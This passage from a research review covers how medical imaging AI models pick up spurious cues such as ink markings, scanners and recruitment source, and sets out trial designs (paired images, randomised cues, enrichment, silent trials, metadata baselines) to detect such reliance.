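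Four of the 18 models combined in ADAE also use the patient's age and sex, the lesion's position on the body and the size of the image. Image size can depend on the camera and on how a clinic stores its files, so it could act as a shortcut. Running ADAE on the same photographs with a different recorded size would directly measure how much it relies on that input.

The New York study examined one feature of the surrounding skin, sun damage, which two reviewers recorded in 86% of the images. Melanomas made up 16.9% of the lesions in sun-damaged skin and 8.2% of the others. Among lesions that were not melanomas, ADAE wrongly flagged 67% of those in sun-damaged skin and 40% of those in undamaged skin.

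A model that relied on sun damage would produce this pattern, but so could one that looked only at the lesion, because sun-damaged skin tends to have more lentigines (flat brown spots). ADAE wrongly flagged 87% of these, compared with 45% of moles. Sun damage is also a real risk factor for melanoma, so using it might be legitimate. Melanomas in undamaged skin would be the most informative cases, because a model relying on sun damage should tend to miss them, but there were only about seven, too few to tell whether ADAE did.

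Reviewers could record ink, rulers and hair in the same way, without enrolling new patients. Marchetti and colleagues made all the study's images public, so other researchers could compare ADAE's errors on images with and without each cue, or edit the images and rerun the model.

### The same lesions on three phones

In *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023) found that the output of another skin-cancer model, DERM, often changed with the camera. They photographed suspicious lesions at four UK hospitals with three smartphones, using the same type of magnifying lens. The doctors treating the patients did not see DERM's output, as in shadow running, but the researchers ran the model only after the study had finished.

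For each lesion, DERM scores several possible diagnoses and reports the most serious one whose score is above a set threshold. The study's main results for each phone were as follows.

| | iPhone 6S | iPhone 11 | Samsung S10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for squamous cell carcinoma, biopsied lesions | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.849 |
| AUC for basal cell carcinoma, biopsied lesions | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.872 |
| Sensitivity for any cancer | 95.7% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
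| Specificity for any cancer | 41.6% | 45.0% | 54.5% |
| Sensitivity for atypical moles | 86.4% | 59.1% | 38.1% |

Marsden and colleagues take the similar AUCs for the main cancers as a sign that DERM works well with different cameras. But DERM gave the same lesion the same label on both iPhones only 72.9% of the time. Agreement between the Samsung and the iPhones was lower, at 60.3% for the 6S and 61.7% for the 11. As in the ink experiment, many scores may have shifted together, which barely affects the AUC but changes the label of any lesion whose score crosses a threshold.

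Some of the disagreement may not come from the phones. Two photographs taken on the same phone would also differ slightly in angle, focus and lighting, and the study did not report a same-phone comparison. The disagreement between the two iPhones gives a rough idea of how large this variation might be, although they are different models and some of the disagreement may come from their cameras. Replacing one of them with the Samsung lowered agreement by a further 11 to 13 points, which is more likely to be an effect of the phone. The large drop in sensitivity for atypical moles was measured on only about 22 moles.

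This dependence on the phone is not itself a shortcut. Almost every lesion was photographed with all three phones, so knowing which phone was used did not help predict which patients were ill. This dependence could affect accuracy at a hospital that photographed its high-risk patients with one phone and everyone else with another. The researchers could detect the dependence because they photographed the same patients with different phones.

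### COVID-19 X-rays in real time

Models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had performed extremely well on public datasets, partly because of shortcuts. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) tested one such model at 12 US hospitals. The model had an AUC of 0.70 and an accuracy of 63.5% in real-time use, and was less accurate than radiologists reading the same X-rays, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Diagnostic Tool Underperforms in Detecting COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*.

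The model had looked much better on two public datasets. Christopher Tignanelli, one of the study's leaders, called those earlier results "overly optimistic" in Applied Radiology's *AI-Based Tools Haven’t Reached Diagnostic Potential In COVID-19*. DeGrave and colleagues found a similar drop, but they also tested their models by swapping markers between X-rays. Without such a test, the drop in this study could simply mean that the task was harder.

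The same Applied Radiology article reports that COVID-19 models do well on patients with severe disease but can't reliably identify mild cases. A hospital that X-rays everyone with symptoms will see many more mild cases than appear in a collection drawn from scientific papers, so a model could perform worse there even if it had never used a shortcut.

Good performance on severe cases does not rule out a shortcut either. A model that relied on the patient's position would also do best on severe cases, because staff often X-ray very ill patients lying down. This cue would still be available in a live hospital test. To check whether a model relies on position or on signs of COVID-19, researchers could compare its results for severely ill patients with and without COVID-19 who were X-rayed in the same position.

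Tignanelli and Erich Kummerfeld, another of the study's leaders, offer a different explanation. *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* (Morton, 2022) quotes them as saying that it "may be impossible" to distinguish COVID-19 from other conditions using X-rays alone. That may limit any model's accuracy, but the radiologists did better, which suggests that this model had not reached the limit. The comparison would be less informative if the radiologists had also known the patients' symptoms or medical history.

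### What randomised trials add

When a randomised trial includes few clinicians, its results may depend strongly on which ones take part. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) discusses seven trials completed by 2020, though many more have been completed since. Five of the seven tested models used during endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. Most of the seven had many patients but few clinicians, and five of them enrolled only four to eight clinicians.

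Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors, and a coin toss for each doctor decides whether they always or never work with the model. The chance that all three senior doctors get the model is one in eight. Any difference between the groups of patients could then be due to the doctors' experience.

Clinicians' experience also affects what happens when a model is wrong. Genin and Grote cite an experiment by Tschandl and colleagues on skin-cancer diagnosis. Less experienced clinicians tended to accept the model's advice even when they had been confident in a different diagnosis. Experienced clinicians usually changed their minds only when they were unsure. A junior doctor would be more likely to act on a false alarm caused by a ruler, so a trial with mostly senior doctors might record little or no harm from the same shortcut.

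The same issue affects how widely the Heidelberg study's results apply. Dermatologists with five years' experience or less examined about three quarters of its lesions, and the less experienced dermatologists improved the most. They were probably more willing to follow the model, which helps when it is right but could do harm in a clinic where ink or scale bars often cause it to make errors.

One of the endoscopy trials, by Wang and colleagues, gave the control group a sham AI system so that doctors would not know whether they had the real one. This helps prevent doctors from working harder to compete with a machine. Like randomisation, using a sham system leaves the link between cue and disease unchanged.

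A trial can still reveal that a model is less useful than it seemed in a retrospective study. In a trial by Lin and colleagues, a system for diagnosing childhood cataracts was less accurate than senior consultants, although an earlier retrospective study had found an advantage for AI.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting the results of randomised trials, and SPIRIT is one for their protocols. Both have had extensions for AI since 2020. According to Genin and Grote, researchers following the extensions should explain the model, the clinical setting and how clinicians interact with the model, and detail cases in which the model failed or misled clinicians. By design, the extensions don't prescribe how to run a trial, so researchers can follow them without testing whether the model relies on any cue.

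The requirement to report failures could still help, because a model that relies on a cue makes most of its mistakes on discordant patients. But a list of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how common the cue is among the cases the model got right. In the earlier example of a 1,000-patient trial, 10% of the healthy patients had the cue. The cue was present in 10% of the false alarms from model A, which ignored it, and in 100% of those from model B, which used nothing else. A researcher who knew only that some false alarms contained the cue could not tell the models apart.

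Accuracy studies have a separate checklist, STARD. Heinlein and colleagues in Germany and Marchetti and colleagues in New York both followed it. Heinlein's team told staff to avoid skin markings, while Marchetti's team listed no such rule among its entry criteria. Following STARD evidently does not determine whether a study excludes cues like these, records them or leaves them to chance.

Reviewers who assess the quality of these studies may also be looking for problems other than shortcut learning. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed 11 prospective studies with QUADAS-2, a standard tool that covers how researchers selected patients, ran the test being evaluated and established the correct diagnosis, as well as the timing of these steps and what happened to each patient. A study could do well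 on all of these and still not show whether its model relied on ink.

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found that the models and the dermatologists were about equally accurate, but judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Only one of the 11 studies, the Heidelberg study, reported the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists working with a model. The review lists their sensitivity as 91.9%, but the study's own abstract lists it as 100%. The abstract's figure seems more reliable, because no whole number of detections out of 38 melanomas rounds to 91.9%.

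The review excluded Heinlein and colleagues' results for ADAE because the team had collected the images prospectively but analysed them later. For detecting shortcuts, the timing of the analysis matters less than how staff chose the patients and took the pictures, because a fixed model gives the same output for the same image whenever it runs.

A major reason for the high risk of bias was that the studies included only lesions that doctors already suspected of being melanoma. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues therefore call for studies of unselected patients. These would better show how a model performs in screening, but shortcuts could also inflate its results more. If doctors mark only suspicious lesions, ink will be much more closely linked to melanoma among all patients than among those already chosen for biopsy. Researchers would need to photograph lesions before anyone marks them, or record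 the marks and report the results with and without them.

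## Trial designs that could expose reliance on a cue

Researchers already use some of the trial designs that could expose reliance on a cue, mostly on stored images. Others are still proposals.

The earlier example of a hospital where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease illustrates the results each design would produce. Model A, which detects the disease itself, classifies 85% of patients correctly. Model B, which flags everyone with the cue, classifies 90% correctly, and model C, which flags only patients with both the cue and a sign of disease, classifies 94% correctly.

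### Paired images of the same patient

The most direct design is to take two images of each patient, one with the cue and one without, and run the model on both. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* did this with ink markings, but tested only the model. A clinical trial could do the same by having staff photograph each mole before and after they mark it. This takes little time, and it poses almost no risk if the clinician doesn't see the model's output.

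The researchers then count the decisions that change. Suppose the model flags 30 of 200 harmless moles when they are photographed without ink. When the same moles are photographed with ink, it flags 30 more but no longer flags 4 of the original ones, for a total of 56. The net increase is 26 moles, or 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 18. Comparing 200 inked moles with 200 different moles without ink would give a wider interval for the same increase, about 5 to 21, because the two groups would also differ by chance in how suspicious the moles looked.

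Some decisions would change even without ink, because no two photographs are identical. A second photograph without ink would show how often this happens. If five decisions changed in each direction between the two plain photographs, ordinary variation could explain some of the 34 changes seen with ink, but not why 30 of them went the same way. The study that photographed skin lesions with three phones included no such repeat photographs, which made its results harder to interpret.

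The result counts as reliance if the net change is clearly larger than the change between two plain photographs. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a change would matter. They should also analyse diseased and healthy patients separately, because a cue that raises every score will improve sensitivity and reduce specificity, and the two effects could cancel out in overall accuracy.

Pairing is harder to justify when the second image exposes the patient to more radiation, but it has been done on a large scale. *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* used data from a trial in Malmö, Sweden, in which 14,848 women had both a standard mammogram and tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that shows the breast in layers. The trial compared the two methods for detecting cancer, and tomosynthesis found 41 cancers that the mammograms did not.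 It wasn't designed to detect shortcuts, and all the images came from one type of machine. A second exposure just to change a marker would not benefit the patient, so it would be better to edit the marker digitally.

Some cues cannot be tested with a pair of images that differ only in the cue. X-rays taken before and after a doctor inserts a chest drain show the same patient with and without the cue, but the drain also treats the pneumothorax. A drop in the model's score could mean that the lung had re-expanded, and a steady score could mean that the model had responded to the disease in the first image and to the drain in the second.

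### Assigning the cue at random

Researchers could instead give each patient only one version of the cue, chosen by coin toss. For example, they could randomly assign patients to two scanners, or X-rays to two styles of marker. Random assignment would break the link between cue and disease. At the example hospital, the cue would appear on average in 100 of the 200 diseased patients and 400 of the 800 healthy ones. Model B's accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%, while model A's would stay at 85%.

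Overall accuracy is less informative about a model that uses both the cue and the disease. Model C would be right about 82.5% of patients, close enough to model A's 85% that it might not cause concern. The models differ much more clearly in the share of patients they flag.

| | Diseased, cue assigned | Diseased, no cue | Healthy, cue assigned | Healthy, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 85% | 15% | 15% |
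| Model B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model C | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

In a trial that randomly assigns the cue, the main outcome should be the difference in how often the model flags patients assigned the cue and patients not assigned it, reported separately for diseased and healthy patients. Randomization makes it unlikely that more severe disease in one group explains a large difference.

Unlike editing images, assigning scanners at random tests every difference between the two scanners, including those that nobody can see or has thought of. However, a model that uses only signs of disease may also flag fewer patients on a scanner that produces blurry images. The trial would therefore show that the model's output depends on the scanner, but not that the model had learned to associate that scanner with disease.

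No one appears to have used this design to test for shortcuts in live patients. Randomising a digital marker would take little effort. Randomising scanners would disrupt scheduling, and would be ethical only if both scanners were suitable for the patient. Researchers could not send patients who are too ill to stand to an upright X-ray machine, or assign chest drains at random.

A more ambitious version would also randomise whether doctors see the model's output, producing four groups. Suppose doctors working alone find 70% of diseased patients, whether or not the cue is present. With model C's output, they find 85% of those with the cue but 65% of those without it, because the absence of a flag falsely reassures them. An ordinary randomised trial at the example hospital would show a benefit of 13 percentage points, since 90% of the diseased patients there have the cue. The four-group trial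 would reveal a gain of 15 points with the cue and a loss of 5 without it.

Of these designs, only this one directly measures how reliance on a cue affects care. It is also expensive, because estimating the difference between the two effects as precisely as an ordinary trial estimates the average effect would take about four times as many patients. It makes more sense to run such a trial after a cheaper test has found that the model relies on the cue.

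### Recruiting more discordant patients

When researchers can't change the cue, they can look for patients in whom it doesn't match the disease. The most important group is usually diseased patients without the cue, whom a model with a shortcut may miss. The number needed to estimate the model's sensitivity in this group is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the sensitivity, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. The required number of patients is largest when p is 0.5, so researchers who don't know the sensitivity can safely use that value. With that value and a margin of 10 percentage points, they need about 96 patients.

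At the example hospital, only 2% of patients have the disease without the cue, so the trial would have to enrol about 4,800 people to include 96 of them. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require 384 such patients, and so about 19,200 participants. The New York study of the melanoma model ADAE had about seven melanomas in skin without sun damage. With seven patients, the margin could be nearly 40 points.

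Enrolling only patients without the cue would be of limited help, because staff can see whether the cue is present but don't yet know who has the disease. At the example hospital, 20 of the 740 patients without the cue have the disease, so researchers would still need to enroll about 3,550 such patients to find 96 with the disease.

A cheaper design is to save everyone's images, wait for routine care to establish the diagnoses, and then analyze the discordant patients in detail. This works only if doctors look for the disease as carefully in patients without the cue as in those with it. Otherwise, some patients who have the disease but not the cue will never be diagnosed, and if the model misses them too, the study will count those misses as correct results. Extra tests would solve this problem, but an invasive test such as a biopsy is hard to justify in a patient who seems to be at low risk.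 Following these patients for months or years is safer but slower.

An enriched sample contains a larger share of discordant patients than the hospital does, so the model's overall accuracy on the sample can't be taken as its accuracy at the hospital. Researchers who collect, say, 100 patients from each of the four groups at the example hospital can correct for this by weighting each group's result by that group's share of the hospital's patients.

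| Patients | Share at the hospital | Model A correct | Model B correct | Model C correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and cue | 18% | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Disease, no cue | 2% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Cue, no disease | 8% | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| Neither | 72% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Enriched sample | | 85% | 50% | 67.5% |
| Reweighted to the hospital | | 85% | 90% | 94.1% |

For model C, the reweighted figure is 0.18 × 85% + 0.02 × 0% + 0.08 × 85% + 0.72 × 100%, or 94.1%. This is how accurate the model would be at the hospital. A report should also include the result for each group, because the model would be wrong for every patient in the group with 0% accuracy.

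Enrichment makes the estimate of hospital-wide accuracy less precise. For model A, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points with 400 patients enrolled without enrichment. It would be 5.2 points with 100 patients from each of the four groups, because the hospital's largest group would make up only a quarter of the sample.

Experimental evidence supports the need for reweighting. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) deliberately assembled unrepresentative sets of Swedish mammograms. All three AI systems they tested had higher AUCs when the cancers came from Philips machines and the healthy images from GE machines, and lower AUCs when they reversed the pairing. When they chose each system's threshold using the reversed set and applied that threshold to a representative set, false positives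 rose by 59% to 137%.

The same results would appear if the systems gave Philips images higher scores whether or not the woman had cancer, so they don't show that the systems had learned to associate Philips machines with cancer. A poor result on discordant patients is a reason to test the cue directly, by pairing or random assignment, before concluding that the model learned a shortcut.

### Silent trials with masked images

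In a silent trial, researchers can run the model on altered copies of each image without affecting care. One copy could be a negative control, such as a chest X-ray with the lungs masked.

A model that detects pneumonia on the masked copies might still rely on different information in whole images. The evidence that it uses the same information in both would be stronger if the healthy patients with the highest scores on masked images were also the ones the model wrongly flagged on whole images. A radiologist should also examine the masked images, as in the experiments by Sourget and colleagues, in case a real sign of the disease is still visible.

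Results from Sourget and colleagues also support running this test at the hospital that plans to use the model. They trained models to detect pneumonia on Spanish X-rays with the lungs removed. The AUC fell from 0.74 on similar images to 0.52 on X-rays from the US NIH collection, so the information outside the lungs may have been specific to the Spanish data. However, the US images included the lungs, which were absent from the training images, and this may have contributed to the drop. Models trained on whole Spanish X-rays reached an AUC of only 0.62 on the US images.

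Even without masking, a silent trial can reveal an unsuspected problem. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

The researchers first noticed that the new patients were younger and that the affected side differed. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then found that the original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the original type of model again, the AUC rose to 0.84. This was in effect a paired experiment, since the kidneys were the same and only how the files were prepared had changed.

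All the training images were JPEGs, so the file format could not have helped the model tell which infants needed surgery and was probably not a shortcut. The silent trial exposed the model's dependence on the format because the format changed between training and use. It would not have exposed reliance on a cue that stayed the same and continued to predict surgery.

Silent trials are already in use and are relatively easy to approve. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that running a chest X-ray model silently allowed UK hospitals to approve the project as a service evaluation. In the US, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies usually qualify for a faster ethics review, although the reviewers must also decide whether the model counts as a medical device.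 The guide recommends testing the model on difficult inputs, such as images with severe distortion from metal, before it can influence care. Masked images would be a natural addition to these tests.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running silent trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers run them and measure their results in very different ways. A hospital that learns only that a model "passed" a silent trial therefore can't tell whether anyone checked the model for shortcuts.

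### Hospitals and periods where the link differs

Researchers can also compare hospitals where the cue appears in different proportions of diseased patients. If those proportions were 90%, 70% and 50% at three hospitals, model A's sensitivity would be 85% at all three, model B's would be 90%, 70% and 50%, and model C's would be about 77%, 60% and 43%. Zech and colleagues created similar differences by selecting stored images, but a prospective study could choose hospitals where the proportions already differ.

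Discordant patients are also easier to find at a hospital where the cue is less strongly linked to disease. If 20% of patients have the disease and half of those lack the cue, researchers need to enrol about 960 people to find 96 diseased patients without the cue. If only 10% of diseased patients lacked the cue, they would need to enrol about 4,800.

Hospitals also differ in disease severity and image quality, and three hospitals are too few to separate these explanations. Comparing diseased patients with and without the cue within each hospital would help. If model C missed the disease in patients without the cue at all three, a general difference between the hospitals would be an unlikely cause.

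Studying one hospital before and after a change, such as the replacement of a scanner, keeps more of the circumstances the same. If the hospital has been sending its sickest patients to one machine, replacing it may remove a cue from those patients' images. Researchers could compare the change in the model's AUC with the change over the same months at a hospital that kept its scanners. If the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.80 at the first hospital and from 0.88 to 0.87 at the second, the additional drop of 0.09 would be hard to attribute to a seasonal change in patients.

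But a new scanner also changes the images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography model on past images from five UK screening services. The model recommended further tests for 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one.

The researchers then ran the model silently at 12 screening sites. At first, it recommended further tests for 11.3% of women at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold. The breast-level AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier data, so the model was still ranking the images well even though it was flagging too many.

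Losing a shortcut would usually damage the ranking, so this pattern looks more like a general shift in scores. It is not strong evidence that the model had no shortcut, because screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women and the study was not designed to test a cue whose link with cancer had changed.

Changing which patients go to which scanner would be more informative than changing the scanner. If a hospital stopped sending sicker patients to one of its two machines but kept both machines, the images would look the same and only the link between scanner and disease would change. A model that relied on the scanner as a cue would become less accurate, while one that relied on signs of the disease would not. This comparison costs little if the hospital is changing its routine anyway, and no patient needs an extra scan.

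Researchers should fix the dates, threshold and main outcome before they see the results. Kelly and colleagues found that both the model's and the readers' performance varied widely from week to week, so someone who chose the periods afterwards could easily find a drop or avoid one. Studies often compare sites and periods, but fixing those comparisons in advance around an expected change in a cue is still mostly a proposal.

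### Adding a metadata baseline

Researchers can compare a model that uses only metadata with the image model, and then with a combination of the two. If the combination performs no better than the metadata model, the image model adds nothing useful to the hospital's records.

Suppose the cue at the example hospital is the scanner, so the baseline uses the scanner and has an AUC of 0.90. Adding model B to the baseline leaves the AUC at 0.90, while adding model A raises it to 0.96, even though model A alone scores only 0.85. This comparison therefore favours model A, which detects the disease, whereas an ordinary accuracy study would not.

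Combining the baseline with model C also gives 0.96. Model C passes because it adds information from the sign of disease, although at its usual threshold it still misses every diseased patient who lacks the cue. Comparison with a baseline can therefore expose a model that uses little except recorded cues, but not one that uses both cues and signs of disease. If a cue was not recorded, an image model that detects it would improve on the baseline, and the cue could be mistaken for useful medical information.

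The baseline needs detailed records. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 498 systems in the UK and found differences in image-processing software, settings, dose and components. Two machines from the same manufacturer may therefore produce different images. Much of this information is in the header of each image file, so collecting it takes little effort and requires no additional procedure for the patient. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) reports an eight-month silent trial in Birmingham that recorded details including the manufacturer of the mammography machine, and a baseline would need at least that much.

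Researchers can also examine the model's results within each type of machine, as in the German study of ADAE. Kwong and colleagues' corrected kidney model had AUCs of 0.89, 0.92 and 0.93 on images from the three main manufacturers in its second silent trial, close to its overall AUC of 0.91. The model might still have used cues that varied between patients on the same machine.

### The UK study of COVID-19 detection from sound

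A UK study of whether AI could detect COVID-19 from recorded coughs and speech combined several of these ideas. It is a useful precedent for imaging because the researchers expected misleading cues, recorded many of them, and specified their main analysis in advance.

In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 papers that reported evidence that COVID-19 could be detected from sound, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. There was good reason to be cautious about these results, because *Sounds of COVID-19* had already shown that deliberately adding biases to such data could make a model look better.

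Volunteers recorded themselves at home coughing, breathing out sharply and reading a sentence. The researchers linked each recording to a laboratory test and obtained usable data from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 were infected.

The volunteers came from NHS Test and Trace, which mainly tested people who had symptoms or had been in contact with an infected person, and from REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of the population. In *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022) examined the first 37,018 complete submissions.

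| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT | 164 | 22,857 |

A rule that classified everyone from Test and Trace as infected and everyone from REACT as uninfected would have been correct for 97% of participants. Recruitment caused part of this imbalance. Test and Trace at first invited people only after a positive result, and people with symptoms but a negative result were much less likely to join.

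A speaker's cough or blocked nose may be audible in a recording, although how they joined the study is not. About 97% of the infected volunteers reported symptoms, compared with 23% of the others. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 in people recruited because of symptoms, but would be 0.15 in a random sample of a population with 2% infected.

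The best model reached an AUC of 0.846 when volunteers were split at random into training and test groups. The AUC fell to 0.619 (confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644) in a test group of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people matched by recruitment source, age band, gender and six items about symptoms and asthma. It was 0.621 in a matched group of people who joined later.

The model might have missed a real sound of COVID-19 because symptoms were easier to learn. To test this, the researchers retrained it on matched volunteers. The AUC in the matched test group rose only to 0.635. The new training group was much smaller, at 5,198 people, so the model could still have missed a subtle sound, but there was no sign of a strong one.

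Pigoli and colleagues compared a simpler sound model with a predictor that used only the volunteers' recorded details. They also created a test group enriched with unusual combinations, including infected people without symptoms, older infected people and uninfected people from Test and Trace.

| Test group | Sound only (AUC) | Recorded details only (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Enriched | 0.73 | 0.89 |
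| Matched | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The sound model's score fell by only 0.07 in the enriched group and by another 0.13 with matching. A study that used only enrichment would have reached a much more favourable conclusion. Enrichment makes unusual patients more common, but the cue can still predict the disease unless it is equally common in patients with and without the disease.

The score for recorded details in the matched group was 0.59. The details used for matching could not have separated infected from uninfected people there, so this score must have come from information the matching left out, such as other symptoms or exact age within each band. The sound model's 0.60 could have a similar explanation.

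Coppock and colleagues looked for unmeasured differences between infected and uninfected people by replacing each infected person's sound measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person. A classifier still scored 0.55 on the altered data, although none of the sounds came from anyone with COVID-19. The researchers interpret this as a sign of such differences, but say the evidence is inconclusive.

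The study also tested whether sound added anything to a symptom questionnaire. In a simulated general population, where 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the AUC was 0.757 for symptoms and basic personal details, 0.733 for sound alone and 0.787 for both together. The 0.03 increase from adding sound to the questionnaire was highly statistically significant, but neither the questionnaire alone nor the combination was consistently more useful in practice.

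The researchers measured usefulness by assigning a value to each outcome and averaging the values over everyone tested. Suppose isolating an infected person prevents one infection, each isolation does harm equal to 0.2 infections, and a negative result has no effect. If 2% of people were infected, a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% would do net harm equal to about one infection per 100 people tested. If 10% were infected, its net benefit would equal preventing three infections per 100. Researchers could do the same calculation in an imaging trial by assigning values to missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies and using sensitivity and specificity reweighted to the hospital's patients.

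A cough is a real symptom of COVID-19, so the model was not necessarily using a shortcut in the strict sense. But recruitment had strengthened the link between symptoms and infection, and people could report their symptoms without an AI model. In imaging, the choice of scanner or an urgent order could be linked to disease in the same way, and matching patients on that cue could remove its effect if the hospital had recorded it.

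Matching shrank Pigoli and colleagues' test group from 11,121 people to 1,968. They recommend watching for imbalances during recruitment and making an extra effort to enrol the missing groups. In this study, that would have meant inviting many more people who had symptoms but tested negative.

### A combined protocol

The designs cover different gaps, as the following table shows.

| Design | Current use | Needs a named cue? | Can it catch an unknown cue? | Does it measure harm at the site? |
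|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired images | Used in experiments | Yes | Rarely | Only if combined with how often the cue appears |
| Random assignment of the cue | Proposal | Yes, but a scanner is specific enough | Yes, if it differs between the scanners | Only if access to the model is also randomised |
| More discordant patients | Used in test sets; proposal for recruitment | Yes | No | Measures errors, after reweighting |
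| Masked images in a silent trial | Masking and silent trials used separately; combination proposed | No | Yes, if it lies outside the mask | No |
| Sites or periods with different links | Used, but rarely planned around a cue | Usually | Yes, if its link with the disease changes | Measures errors at the sites and times studied |
| Metadata baseline | Used | Needs recorded variables | Only if it is closely tied to them | No, but shows whether the model adds information |

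A practical protocol would begin with a silent trial at three or more hospitals, including at least one where the main suspected cue is less strongly linked to the disease. Beforehand, the researchers would publish a list of suspected cues, the model's threshold and the size of change that would count as reliance. During the trial, they would save the header of every image file, build the metadata baseline, and run the model on whole and masked images.

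During the silent trial, researchers would test each suspected cue on a few hundred patients. Where repeat photographs are harmless, staff would take one with the cue and two without. Otherwise, the researchers would edit the image to change the cue and make a control edit elsewhere in it. Hospitals with interchangeable scanners would randomly assign patients to them. The trial would continue until it included about 96 patients who had the disease but whose images lacked the main cue. The researchers would report the model's sensitivity in those patients and its accuracy reweighted to each hospital.

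A model that relied heavily on a cue would go back to its developers, while one that passed could proceed to a randomised trial of whether it helps doctors. The trial would report results separately for patients with and without the cue. If a hospital wanted to keep a model that relied on a stable and useful cue, the trial could also randomise the cue, provided this was safe. Most of the additional cost would come from establishing reliable diagnoses for thousands of patients, because running the model on extra copies of their images costs little.

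This protocol would still miss some shortcuts. The mask wouldn't remove a cue inside the lungs, and if nobody had named or recorded that cue, there would be no paired test or baseline for it. If it also accompanied the disease equally often at every hospital, comparing sites wouldn't reveal it. Researchers would also struggle to test a named cue that they couldn't safely assign or cleanly edit, such as a chest drain, because patients with and without drains probably also differ in disease severity. If a cue appeared only after the trial, for example because a software update changed how one ward's images looked, the hospital would have to test the model again to find it.

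## Whether inspecting the model can find what a trial misses

Even a carefully designed trial can miss a cue that nobody suspected. Inspecting the model might reveal it, but researchers disagree about whether hospitals should require inspection before using a model or accept good trial results alone.

### Validation or explanation

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two positions. On the Validation View, clinicians are justified in using a model's output if the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, they also need an explanation of why the model produced that output, however well the model did in validation.

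Holm's main examples of the Validation View are London (2019) and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021). They point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Ghassemi and colleagues want AI to be validated in the same way, with tests in as many different populations as possible and evidence that patients do better. They also think explanations can mislead, because most come from a separate method that approximates the model after the fact and may not show how the model actually reached its output.

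The comparison with drugs is weaker for shortcuts. A drug acts on the patient's body, which stays much the same when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts sending its sickest patients to a different scanner. A shortcut works only while the cue accompanies the disease, and staff can unknowingly change that. Testing in many populations helps only if the link between cue and disease differs between them.

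DeGrave and colleagues think accuracy is not enough, because their COVID-19 models scored almost perfectly on familiar data while relying partly on markers. Holm agrees that accuracy is not enough, but for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. Doctors are supposed to make many decisions together with the patient. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, a model recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. A doctor who knows only that the model is usually right can't tell the patient why this is better than the alternatives.

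Holm accepts that validation may be enough for decisions that doctors and patients do not make together. The argument therefore gives little reason to require explanations for a model that sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays, although a shortcut in such a model could do serious harm.

Genin and Grote are between the two camps. They consider randomised trials necessary but not sufficient, and want researchers to identify the mechanism behind any improvement. By "mechanism" they mean an "institutional and procedural pathway", or how working with the model changed the way doctors diagnose and treat patients. They suggest comparing doctors' decisions in the two arms and observing how staff work.

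Such a study could fully explain how changes in care produced a benefit and still miss a shortcut. It might find that patients were diagnosed sooner because radiologists read the flagged images first, without showing whether the model flagged those images based on signs of disease or on the scanner used.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers don't have to choose between evaluation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. They could also show which variables researchers should balance between the trial's arms. However, balancing the arms doesn't change the link between a suspected shortcut cue and the disease, so it would be more useful to record the cue and report results separately for cases with and without it.

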